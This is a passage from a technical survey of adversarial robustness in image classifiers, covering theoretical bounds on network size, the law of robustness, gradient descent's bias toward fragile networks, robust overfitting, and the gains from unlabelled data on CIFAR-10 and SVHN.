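Networks in use are already large enough to classify their training images robustly. Li and colleagues note that adversarial training had reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, while robust accuracy on unseen images stayed much lower. If network size is the bottleneck, then unseen images must require a much larger network than the training images do.

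### Unseen inputs can require exponential size

Li and colleagues proved that this can happen, even when a linear rule separates the two classes perfectly. Their construction starts from a grid:

1. Place points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with spacing s. If s = 0.2, there are five positions along each axis and 5^(d−1) points altogether.
2. Label every point +1 or −1 in any way at all. Set the last coordinate very slightly above 1/2 for the points labelled +1, and very slightly below 1/2 for the others.
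3. Checking the last coordinate is now a perfect linear rule. A robust classifier exists too, because the points are at least s apart. It finds the nearest grid position and looks up the label.
4. An attacker can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2 with a tiny change. A robust classifier therefore has to know the label from the grid position alone.
5. Since the labels were arbitrary, a network that can be robust for every choice of labels must be able to produce every pattern of answers on the grid. Its VC dimension is then at least 5^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with p, so p has to grow exponentially with d.

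Different labellings might need differently wired networks, so the full proof embeds them all in one larger network. It also allows the classifier to misclassify a small share of the inputs. The resulting bound on p is of order s^(−(d−1)/6). With s = 0.2 and d = 3,072, this is roughly 10³⁵⁸ parameters. Without an attacker, a linear rule with 3,072 weights is enough, and an efficient algorithm can learn one.

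Li and colleagues conjecture from this that robust accuracy on unseen images is low because of the limited expressive power of networks, not because of the training algorithms. The theorem is weak support for that. The labels in its task follow no pattern, so a training set contains no information about the label of a grid position that it doesn't include. A learner would have to see most of the 5^(d−1) positions, which makes the task an equally extreme example of too little data. Classifying photographs can't be much like this task either, because people recognise photographs under small changes with brains that have far fewer than 10³⁵⁸ parts of any kind.

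### How many dimensions photographs have

Most arrangements of 3,072 pixel values look like static. Photographs may occupy a much thinner part of the space, a curved surface on which it takes only k numbers to specify a position, with k far below d. Li and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds for this case that are exponential in k, or nearly so, instead of d. If s is again the distance between the classes, measured by the largest change to any coordinate, some tasks on the surface require a number of parameters of order at least:

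$$\left(s\,\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

To see what this means for CIFAR-10, set d to 3,072 and s to 16/255. That is the smallest distance at which a classifier could still resist changes of 8/255, and it makes the bound as strong as possible. Without the unknown constant factor, the bound is:

| Dimension k of the surface | Parameters required |
|---|---|
| 26 | about 145 |
| 34 | about 6,500 |
| 50 | about 50 million |
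| 100 | about 10²³ |

So the exponential bound has no practical force unless k is around 50 or more. It reaches a billion parameters at k = 55.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated k from the distances between neighbouring images. On a k-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around an image should multiply the number of neighbours within it by about 2^k. The estimates were 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, depending on the number of neighbours used. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) used a newer method and found values between about 16 and 34 for the CIFAR-10 pictures of birds and cats.

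At those values the lower bound is far below the size of any network that people use for the task. But the conclusion depends heavily on k. Fawzi and colleagues' generator for CIFAR-10 had 100 latent numbers, and k = 100 would put the bound at 10²³. Pope and colleagues checked their method on artificial pictures generated from ten free numbers and got estimates close to ten. No such check exists for real photographs, which may not lie on a surface at all.

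The upper bound is too large to be a useful estimate. With k = 26 and classes twice as far apart, it is around 10⁸⁴ parameters, even ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. It also assumes that the attacker must stay on the surface, whereas real attacks add noise that no camera would produce.

### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke found a much milder requirement in 2021, which doesn't depend on a specially chosen labelling. Their law of robustness applies to functions that fit noisy labels. If inputs have length about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1, then a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least about:

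$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

When L is small, small changes to the input can't change the output much. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but L is then at least about √d. A smooth fit, with L around 1, takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, the property behind Fawzi and colleagues' result about generators. If inputs are distributed like a Gaussian in d dimensions, the probability that any function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by more than t is at most about e^(−dt²/(2L²)). With L = 1 and d = 3,072, the typical deviation is about 0.02. A smooth function in a high-dimensional space is therefore almost constant, so it can rarely reach both +1 and −1.

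Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the function fits all of them. Leaving constants rough, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fix one function before drawing the data. If its average is zero or less, it has to be at least 1 above its average on every input labelled +1, which is about half of them. If its average is positive, the same holds for the inputs labelled −1, with the direction reversed.
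2. Each of these n/2 large deviations has a probability of at most about e^(−d/(2L²)). The inputs are independent, so the function fits them all with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/(4L²)).
3. If each parameter has M noticeably different settings, a network with p parameters can represent about M^p noticeably different functions.
4. By the union bound, the chance that any of them has Lipschitz constant L and fits the labels is at most M^p · e^(−nd/(4L²)). This is negligible unless p log M is at least nd/(4L²), which rearranges to the law, with an extra logarithm.

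The law is weaker when the labels are only partly random. The noise level σ² is the average squared error that even the best predictor makes on new data. A function can have a training error below σ² only by fitting some of the noise, and the law multiplies √(nd/p) by the difference between σ² and the training error.

### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

With nd at about 154 million, the formula gives L ≥ 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, L ≥ 3.9 for one with 10 million, and L ≥ 1 for one with 154 million. It is tempting to read 154 million as the size at which robustness on CIFAR-10 becomes possible. But several changes to the calculation, each of them reasonable, move the figure a long way:

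- L = 1 is stricter than the benchmark. The usual attack changes an image by about 6% of its length, so a network that outputs exactly ±1 on the images is safe if L is below about 16. The formula allows that from about 550,000 parameters.
- CIFAR-10 labels are mostly correct. If one label in a hundred were flipped at random, in a task with two classes, the noise level would be about 0.04. A perfect fit with L = 1 would then take about 240,000 parameters. With no noise at all, the law gives no lower limit.
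- Photographs may have far fewer effective dimensions than pixel values. With 26 in place of 3,072, nd falls to 1.3 million.
- The constant in front of the square root matters. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a full proof with a constant of 1/512, which nobody has tried to optimise. With that constant, the proved bound rules out L = 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters.

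Pope and colleagues found some support for counting effective dimensions instead of pixels. They trained ordinary classifiers on generated pictures of two dog breeds. Pictures generated from more free numbers took more examples to learn, while adding pixels made almost no difference. The experiment didn't involve attacks, so it only suggests that pixel count is the wrong measure of d.

Without the assumption that inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the known lower bound on L has no factor of d. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang showed that for any bounded data and networks with bounded weights, L is at least of order √(n/p). On CIFAR-10, this bound would allow L = 1 with about 50,000 parameters. The figure of 154 million therefore depends on an assumption about how photographs are distributed, and the scaling with nd is a better guide to the theory than the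 number itself.

### Extensions from 2026

The third step of the proof fails if weights can be arbitrarily large, because M then has no limit. Three-layer networks do need a limit on the weights, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed some with huge weights that violate the law. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that the law holds for two-layer networks regardless of the size of the weights. Shmalo proved this in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (July 2026) for ReLU and other piecewise-linear networks, up to one logarithmic factor.

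Shmalo's proof counts functions instead of parameter settings. Each hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network creates a kink, an abrupt change in the function's slope, along a hyperplane. Kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel, because most points on one hyperplane don't lie on any other. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't change its slope by more than 2L at a kink. So if L is small, any huge weights must come from units that share a hyperplane and mostly cancel, and a network with moderate weights can compute the same function. The rest of the argument then works as before.

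Under the theorem, L is at least about √(n/m) for a network with m hidden units and n training examples, so a smooth fit needs roughly one hidden unit per example. Shmalo also built a smooth fit with 2n hidden units for well-separated data in high dimensions, so the requirement is close to exact for such data. The conjecture remains open for most networks with smooth activation functions.

Peter's paper, from November, relaxes other assumptions by extending the law to log-concave distributions, a broader family, and to training examples that depend on one another, as successive states of a random process do. It also improves the law for mixtures of several clusters. Photographs of ten kinds of object are probably more like such a mixture than like a single cluster. The earlier bound depended on the cluster least favourable to the law, whereas Peter's uses an average over the clusters. For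 a network with ten outputs, the bound on L is weaker by a factor of about three, unless the noise is independent of the input. None of this tests whether photographs satisfy the assumptions.

The Lipschitz constant L is also an awkward measure for a classifier, because multiplying all of a network's output scores by 100 multiplies L by 100 without changing any answers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, March 2026) replaces L with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. If p is at least n and the classifier fits noisy labels better than is possible on new data, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), or 1/√d if that is larger. With p close to n, an average change of about 2% of an image's length would be enough to flip the answer at CIFAR-10's dimension, ignoring constants. A large average distance again requires about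 nd parameters.

That theorem covers only finite families of classifiers. For ordinary networks, von Berg and colleagues use a related measure based on output scores. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures increased with network width. This agrees with the theory, but wider networks could have a larger average distance for other reasons. The average can also be large while many images remain easy to attack.

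### Smooth fits and unseen inputs

All these versions of the law concern how smoothly a network can fit its training labels. Robust accuracy on unseen inputs is a different quantity, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied the connection in February. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and an attacker with Euclidean radius ε, they show that:

$$\text{robust training loss} \;\leq\; \left(\sqrt{\text{training loss}} + L\varepsilon\right)^2$$

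The loss here is squared error. A perfect fit with L = 1 has a robust training loss of at most 0.0036 at a radius of 0.06. But on new inputs the robust loss is at least σ², because label noise is unpredictable. If the labels are coin tosses, σ² is 1, and the function is almost perfectly robust on its training set but predicts new labels no better than chance.

More and colleagues then asked whether requiring a small robust loss changes the minimum L. Over the whole class of smooth functions, the bound remains of order n^(1/d), which Wu and colleagues had already proved for ordinary fitting. For only those functions with a small robust loss, the bound does depend on the radius. But n^(1/d) is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, and the bound doesn't include the number of parameters. So no theorem of this type yet gives a minimum network size for robust accuracy on unseen photographs.

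Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee smoothness. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One becomes about as smooth as the law allows once p reaches roughly nd. The other, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last, stays fragile at every size. The law rules out some small networks, but whether training produces a smooth large one depends on the design and the algorithm.

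### When fitting the training data exactly does harm

Large networks usually fit their training labels exactly, including the noise, and often have good standard accuracy anyway. But fitting the labels exactly can reduce accuracy under attack. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied methods that predict a number from noisy examples. The best method that fits every example exactly has an error of the same order as the best method of any kind when there is no attacker, but under attack every method that fits exactly has additional error, whatever its size or training algorithm.

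The penalty arises because the attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training example, where the method reproduces that example's noise. With several training examples in reach, the attacker picks the noisiest. The largest noise is typically about 0.7 standard deviations with one example in reach and about 2.7 with 100. More training data puts more examples in reach, so the error under attack can grow with n. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

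This mechanism probably matters little for photographs at the usual radius, because there is rarely a training image within 8/255 of a new image for the attacker to move it onto. But results for linear rules show that fitting noise can also make a rule less robust far from the training points. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes cases in which a linear rule fits noisy data exactly and predicts well on ordinary inputs, while its error under attack grows without limit. The true rule is robust in these cases, so the vulnerability comes entirely from the fitted noise.

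Fitting the training data exactly can make a model less robust even when the data has no noise. According to Peng and Yang's summary, *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) compared the exact fit with the smallest weights to fits that penalise large weights more strongly and lose some accuracy on the training set. The exact fit had the higher error under attack. Peng and Yang also describe work by Hassani and Javanmard on adversarially trained two-layer networks, in which very large networks had the lowest error without an attack, but not under a strong attack.

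These results weaken the law of robustness as an argument for large networks. The law gives the number of parameters needed to fit noise smoothly, and a learner that doesn't fit the noise may need far fewer. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, for example, a linear rule with 10,000 weights averages the noise away and is almost perfectly robust after 25 examples. Larger networks may still be more robust on real data, for instance because adversarial training finds good solutions more easily in them. The theorems can't show this because they give only lower bounds, so the evidence has to come from the measurements of network size for images and language models in later sections.

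## Standard training that misses robust networks which exist

Training can produce a fragile network even when the network is large enough to be robust and the data are plentiful. This case falls under the fourth explanation on Bubeck and colleagues' list, that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. In the simplest version, the training objective doesn't include robustness. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unmodified inputs, so it favours a fragile network over a robust one whenever the fragile one's loss is slightly lower.

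### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a perturbation set S, they distinguish:

$$\text{useful:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

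A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can cancel or reverse the prediction.

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and an input has two coordinates. The first is 4y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is 0.1y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate rule on unperturbed inputs gives the coordinates weights of 4 and 250, and it misclassifies fewer than one input in ten billion. A rule that uses only the first coordinate misclassifies about 3 in 100,000. But if an attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.5, the most accurate rule fails on practically every input, while the one-coordinate rule fails on only about 2 in 10,000. The most robust linear rule gives the second coordinate about a fifth of the first one's weight, whereas the most accurate rule gives it about sixty times as much. Ordinary training would choose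 the most accurate rule, which is fragile, even with unlimited data and computation.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a target class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

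They picked the targets either at random or by a fixed rule, under which every dog might become a cat. The test accuracies were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. With random targets, the small changes might add faint traces of visible cat features, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that these traces account for a little of the accuracy. With fixed targets, the visible features point to the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would call dogs cats and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, where chance is 10%.

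The new networks worked on the test images, so the features they learned are real patterns in the data rather than chance patterns in one training sample. More photographs of the same kind would contain the same features. This is good evidence that ordinary networks are not fragile merely because they were trained on too few examples, but it doesn't show how many examples adversarial training needs.

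The same features can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these images.

In another experiment, they built a training set that contained mostly robust features. They started from a randomly chosen image, adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to a photograph of, for example, a dog, and labelled the result "dog". Ordinary training on such images produced a network with good robust accuracy on the real test set. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. So ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network from suitable data, although here adversarial training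 had already selected the features.

Not every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that they all do. Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns that mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, because a network should be able to learn good general representations from them if they are as useful as natural features.

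### Fragile solutions that fit no better

Gradient descent can also produce a fragile network when a robust one fits the data just as well. Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved this for clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023).

Consider 16 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. Their centres are perpendicular to one another and each is 100 from the origin, so any two centres are about 141 apart. Eight clusters have the label +1 and eight have the label −1, and a typical input is about 1 away from its cluster's centre. Two small ReLU networks classify these inputs almost perfectly:

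- The separating network has one hidden unit per cluster. A negative bias, which is a constant added to the unit's input, keeps the unit at zero on and around the other 15 clusters.
- The averaging network has only two hidden units. One adds up the input's overlaps with all eight positive centres, and the other does the same for the negative centres. The larger total decides the answer.

To fool the separating network, an attacker has to move an input by about 70, which is half the distance to another cluster. Fooling the averaging network takes a change of only slightly more than 25. The attacker subtracts one sixteenth of every centre that shares the input's label and adds one sixteenth of every other centre. This makes the two totals equal, so a slightly larger change in the same direction flips the answer. Each of the 16 pieces has length 6.25, but because they are perpendicular, their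 combined length is only 4 × 6.25 = 25. With 100 clusters, the combined length would be 10, while the separating network's limit would stay near 70.

Gradient descent tends towards networks like the second one. Once it has fitted the training set, it keeps enlarging the weights, and the proportions between them gradually settle. Earlier work had shown that, for very small steps and the usual classification losses, these proportions approach those of a network that satisfies the first-order conditions for the following problem, where f is the network's output:

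$$\min_{\theta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad y_i\, f_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \;\text{ for every training example}$$

The averaging network can output 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one with squared parameters that sum to about 0.11. The separating network needs a sum of about 32, largely because its biases have to be big. Keeping the parameters small therefore conflicts here with making the network resistant to small input changes.

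Gradient descent doesn't always find the smallest possible sum of squared weights, but Frei and colleagues proved that every two-layer ReLU network satisfying the first-order conditions for that minimum is both accurate and fragile, whatever its width. A change of order √(d/k) can make it misclassify an input, where d is the input dimension and k is the number of clusters, while some networks withstand changes of order √d. The same change, up to sign, works on nearly every input and against every such fragile network. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it is informative only when there are many clusters.

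In this task, data, computation and network size are all sufficient. About 1,400 examples meet the theorem's requirement and almost certainly include every cluster. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, then withstands changes of nearly 70 and takes almost no computation.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved an earlier version in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). It covered attacks on the training inputs and required fewer training inputs than dimensions.

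Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps rather than where it ends up. They proved that each hidden unit's weights come close to an average of one class's cluster centres. For k clusters, the proof requires very small starting weights and a dimension of at least order k¹⁰, which is about a trillion for 16 clusters. Their simulation showed the same averaging with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so the effect seems to need far fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

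More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If each training example is labeled with its cluster and not just its class, gradient descent learns one cluster per unit, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order √d. Li, Pan and colleagues also trained networks on the ten labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then merged the outputs into two groups. These networks were more robust than ones trained directly on the two groups. Detailed labels are extra information, so in this sense the fragile networks lacked data. But ordinary ten-class networks are still easy to attack, so ten labels are not detailed enough to make photograph classifiers robust.

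### When the network's design is fixed in advance

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, argue that the usual way of training networks can't produce ones that are both accurate and stable. Suppose someone fixes the number of layers and their widths before training. For certain tasks, and with enough training and test points, three things are true with high probability:

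- Some network of that design labels every point correctly.
- Every network of that design gives a wrong answer near some of the points, after a change as small as one likes to at most two coordinates.
- A network of a different size is correct on every point and everywhere within some small distance of it.

The proof places points at 1/1.5, 1/2.5, 1/3.5 and so on along the first coordinate, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. The true label depends only on this coordinate. The second coordinate is a tiny number δ when the label is 1 and zero when the label is 0, so it gives the label away, much like the extra coordinate in the computationally hard tasks. A network with one hidden layer of nine ReLU units then fails as follows:

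1. The network can label every point correctly by reading the second coordinate alone.
2. The attacker sets that coordinate to zero, so the network has to rely on the first one.
3. Each hidden unit switches on or off at most once along the first coordinate. The network's output therefore consists of at most ten straight pieces.
4. If there are 30 points, at least one piece contains three neighbouring points, with labels 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1. A straight line crosses the threshold between the two answers at most once, so the network gets at least one of the three wrong.
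5. If that point has the label 1, the attack may have caused the error. If it has the label 0, its second coordinate was already zero, so the network was wrong before any attack.

In deeper networks, the numbers of pieces multiply across layers. Two hidden layers of 100 units give at most 101 × 101 = 10,201 pieces, so about 30,600 points are enough. The stable network in the theorem avoids this limit because it has about two hidden units per point, so it grows with the data.

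Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't solve the problem while the design stays fixed, and that more data can make it worse. Both conclusions are right for these tasks, but the theorem covers every network of the chosen design, so a better training algorithm wouldn't help either. The remedy is a larger network, so the result is more about network size than about training.

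The construction also needs points that get closer and closer together. At a radius of 8/255, points with different labels have to be at least 16/255 apart. Only the first four are that far apart, and a few hidden units can separate them. The theorem's guaranteed radius for the stable network shrinks with the fourth power of the amount of data, and with the constants in the proof it is always below 10⁻²⁶.

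*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme interaction between size and training. A two-layer network that is too small can have weight settings that work well on new inputs but that minimising the training loss never finds. The paper also shows that robust accuracy can be limited to a low level when fitting the training set robustly is much harder than fitting it ordinarily.

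### Networks that no algorithm can compute

A second theorem from Bastounis and colleagues shows that, for any fixed network design and any randomised algorithm, there are training sets on which some network of that design minimises the training loss, but the algorithm can't compute that network's outputs, even roughly, with a probability above 1/2.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm reads only finitely many digits of its inputs, with no fixed limit on how many. In the example of the alternating points, if there are enough points, no network of the design fits the labels when δ is exactly zero, but some network fits them perfectly when δ is positive, however small. These two cases require different outputs, and an algorithm that has read a thousand digits of δ, all of them zero, still can't distinguish between them.

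This obstacle differs from the computational hardness of the hidden-key tasks. An algorithm could eventually solve those by trying every key, but unlimited time doesn't help here because the algorithm can't determine which problem it has to solve.

The theorem has little to do with adversarial examples in photographs. On the alternating points, the network that no algorithm can find fits the labels only by relying on δ, so it is fragile anyway. And pixel values are whole numbers, which a computer stores exactly.

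In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2022), Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved related results about reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as in some medical scans. For any whole number K above 2, there are well-behaved problems for which an accurate network exists, but no algorithm can compute one that is correct to K digits with probability above 1/2. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits but may need arbitrarily many training examples, while K − 2 digits take only a few. The limit at K digits would apply even to a machine that could solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can.

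They also explain why accurate reconstruction can be unstable. If two very different images produce nearly the same measurements, any method that recovers both must react strongly to tiny changes in the measurements. They give an algorithm that computes stable and accurate networks under conditions that rule out such pairs of images, and some medical scans meet these conditions. Classification is less demanding than reconstruction because a classifier's score only has to be on the right side of a threshold.

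### What adversarial training and more data would change

Without a new objective, more data would do little to make ordinarily trained networks robust. In the example with two coordinates, the fragile rule is the best ordinary rule no matter how many examples are used. For the 16 clusters, Frei and colleagues' theorem holds with 99% probability for any training set of about 1,400 to 50 million examples. The upper limit comes from the proof method, and nothing suggests that networks become robust beyond it.

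Adversarial training changes the objective to worst-case loss. At a radius of 30, an attacker can fool the averaging network on the training inputs, so this loss is high and the network no longer counts as a good fit. The theorems about gradient descent cover only ordinary training, so they leave open whether adversarial training would find the separating network. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task in which standard losses lead to an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

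For photographs, the choice of objective clearly explains much of the problem, since adversarial training makes networks far more robust than ordinary training does. That choice doesn't explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops on new images, because adversarial training already optimizes for robustness and achieves it on nearly every training image.

Gradient descent may still contribute to the problem. Many networks can fit the attacked training images, and gradient descent may find one that fails on new images, as RERM can in the worst case. But this could happen only with limited data, because a network that resisted every allowed attack on every possible photograph would be robust by definition. As examples are added, fewer fragile networks fit them all. It would therefore be hard to tell whether errors came from gradient descent or from too little data, because adding examples would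 reduce them in both cases.

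## Measurements of robustness as training data grow

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. It fitted the training set even under attack, but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with 87% of unattacked ones. Researchers call the difference between robust accuracy on the training set and on unseen images the robust generalisation gap. It was about 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but small on MNIST. A network that fits its training set but fails on new images often needs more examples, so Schmidt and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the number of training images.

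### Training on subsets

They drew random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. Each subset had equal numbers from every class, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. For every subset size, they trained networks against attacks of several radii, then tested them with 20 steps of PGD, also at several radii. They reported the best accuracy at each subset size and test radius, whichever network and training radius produced it, because they wanted to learn about the data rather than any one network.

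On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. This is weak evidence by itself, because an attack makes the task harder, and harder tasks generally take more examples. The SVHN curves are more informative because additional images kept improving robust accuracy well after standard accuracy had stopped rising. Only SVHN had enough images to show such a plateau. CIFAR-10 had too few to reach one, so how much additional images would help there remained unknown.

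### Robust overfitting

Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust error on test images throughout training. Robust error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the scheduled cut in step size at 100 passes through the data. The network then kept improving on attacked training images but got worse on attacked test images, ending with a robust error of 51.4%.

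Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks rarely behave this way, and people usually train them for as long as they can. Under adversarial training it happened on every collection they tried:

| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
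| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 but the largest increase in error. It has 1,000 classes, though, so it has only about 1,200 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them under attack. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the lowest error that network reached at any point in training, 46.7%.

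Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a 2019 method, trains on the original images and penalises the network when an attack changes its output. Its reported robust error was 43.4%. Plain adversarial training of the same kind of network, stopped at its best point, had a robust error of 42.3% under the same attack.

Early stopping therefore recovered about eight points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without new images or a larger network. Data still played a part, because a network overfits only when its training set is limited. Rice and colleagues tried other standard remedies, such as penalising large weights, masking part of each picture or blending pairs of pictures, but none did noticeably better than early stopping. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to early stopping reduced the robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. Wider networks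 also reached a lower robust error at their best point in training, although they overfitted too.

### Adding unlabelled photographs

Those photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. CIFAR-10 is a subset of it that people selected and labelled by hand. Two groups had independently used the collection in May 2019: Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Their methods are nearly the same:

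1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the new images.
3. Adversarially train another network on both sets.

This works because an ordinary network gives accurate labels even though it is fragile. In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 dimensions, one labelled example gives a rule that is right on 99.996% of ordinary inputs. Averaging 25 inputs labelled by that rule is practically as good as averaging 25 with their true labels. Both groups proved versions of this for the Gaussian model, where a learner needs only as many labels as standard accuracy requires, and the extra examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled.

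Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They used it to pick 50,000 new pictures per class, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. For SVHN, they removed the labels from a large part of the training set. The CIFAR-10 baseline below is a TRADES network. The attack radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.

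| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10: 50,000 labelled and 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| SVHN: 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN: 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN: 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

On SVHN, the missing labels lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones had higher robust accuracy than networks trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

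The first 100,000 unlabelled pictures gave roughly half of the gain from 500,000. That is about seven points of robust accuracy for each tenfold increase in the training set, though Carmon and colleagues warn that the trend is hard to judge because the training was difficult to tune.

They also tested robustness in a way that doesn't depend on finding the best attack. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which allows a guarantee, up to a small chance of error, that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. At a radius of 2/255, the extra images raised the guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%, which is good evidence that the gain isn't an artefact of weak attacks.

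Ordinary training benefited much less from the same pictures. Standard accuracy rose by 0.4 points, to 96.4%, and robust accuracy was 0%. This fits the idea that ordinary learning already had nearly enough data and robust learning did not. But the contrast is smaller when measured as a share of each network's errors, because the new pictures removed about a tenth of the ordinary network's errors and about a sixth of the robust network's errors under attack.

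### What the extra photographs contribute

Uesato and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by hiding labels in CIFAR-10 itself. With 4,000 labelled images, the best earlier method had a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with their labels raised it to 55.5%. The images therefore gave about 94% as much improvement without labels as with them.

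Even bad labels did little harm. Robust accuracy hardly changed when the labelling network's error rate rose from 7% to 23%, and at 48% it was still 6.3 points higher than without the extra images. Uesato and colleagues explain this by splitting robust error into two parts: errors on the original image, and changes in the network's answer when someone attacks the image. On new images, adversarially trained networks fail mostly because their answers change under attack, and a network can be trained to resist such changes without knowing the correct label. On this account, the extra images help mainly by giving the network more examples on which to practise keeping its answer steady.

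The choice of images matters as well. When the 32,000 unlabelled images came from the Tiny Images collection instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.6%, about five points lower. Uesato and colleagues then added larger numbers of Tiny Images to the whole CIFAR-10 training set and tested the networks with a stronger attack:

| Tiny Images added | Layers | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 52.6% |
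| 100,000 | 34 | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 55.0% |
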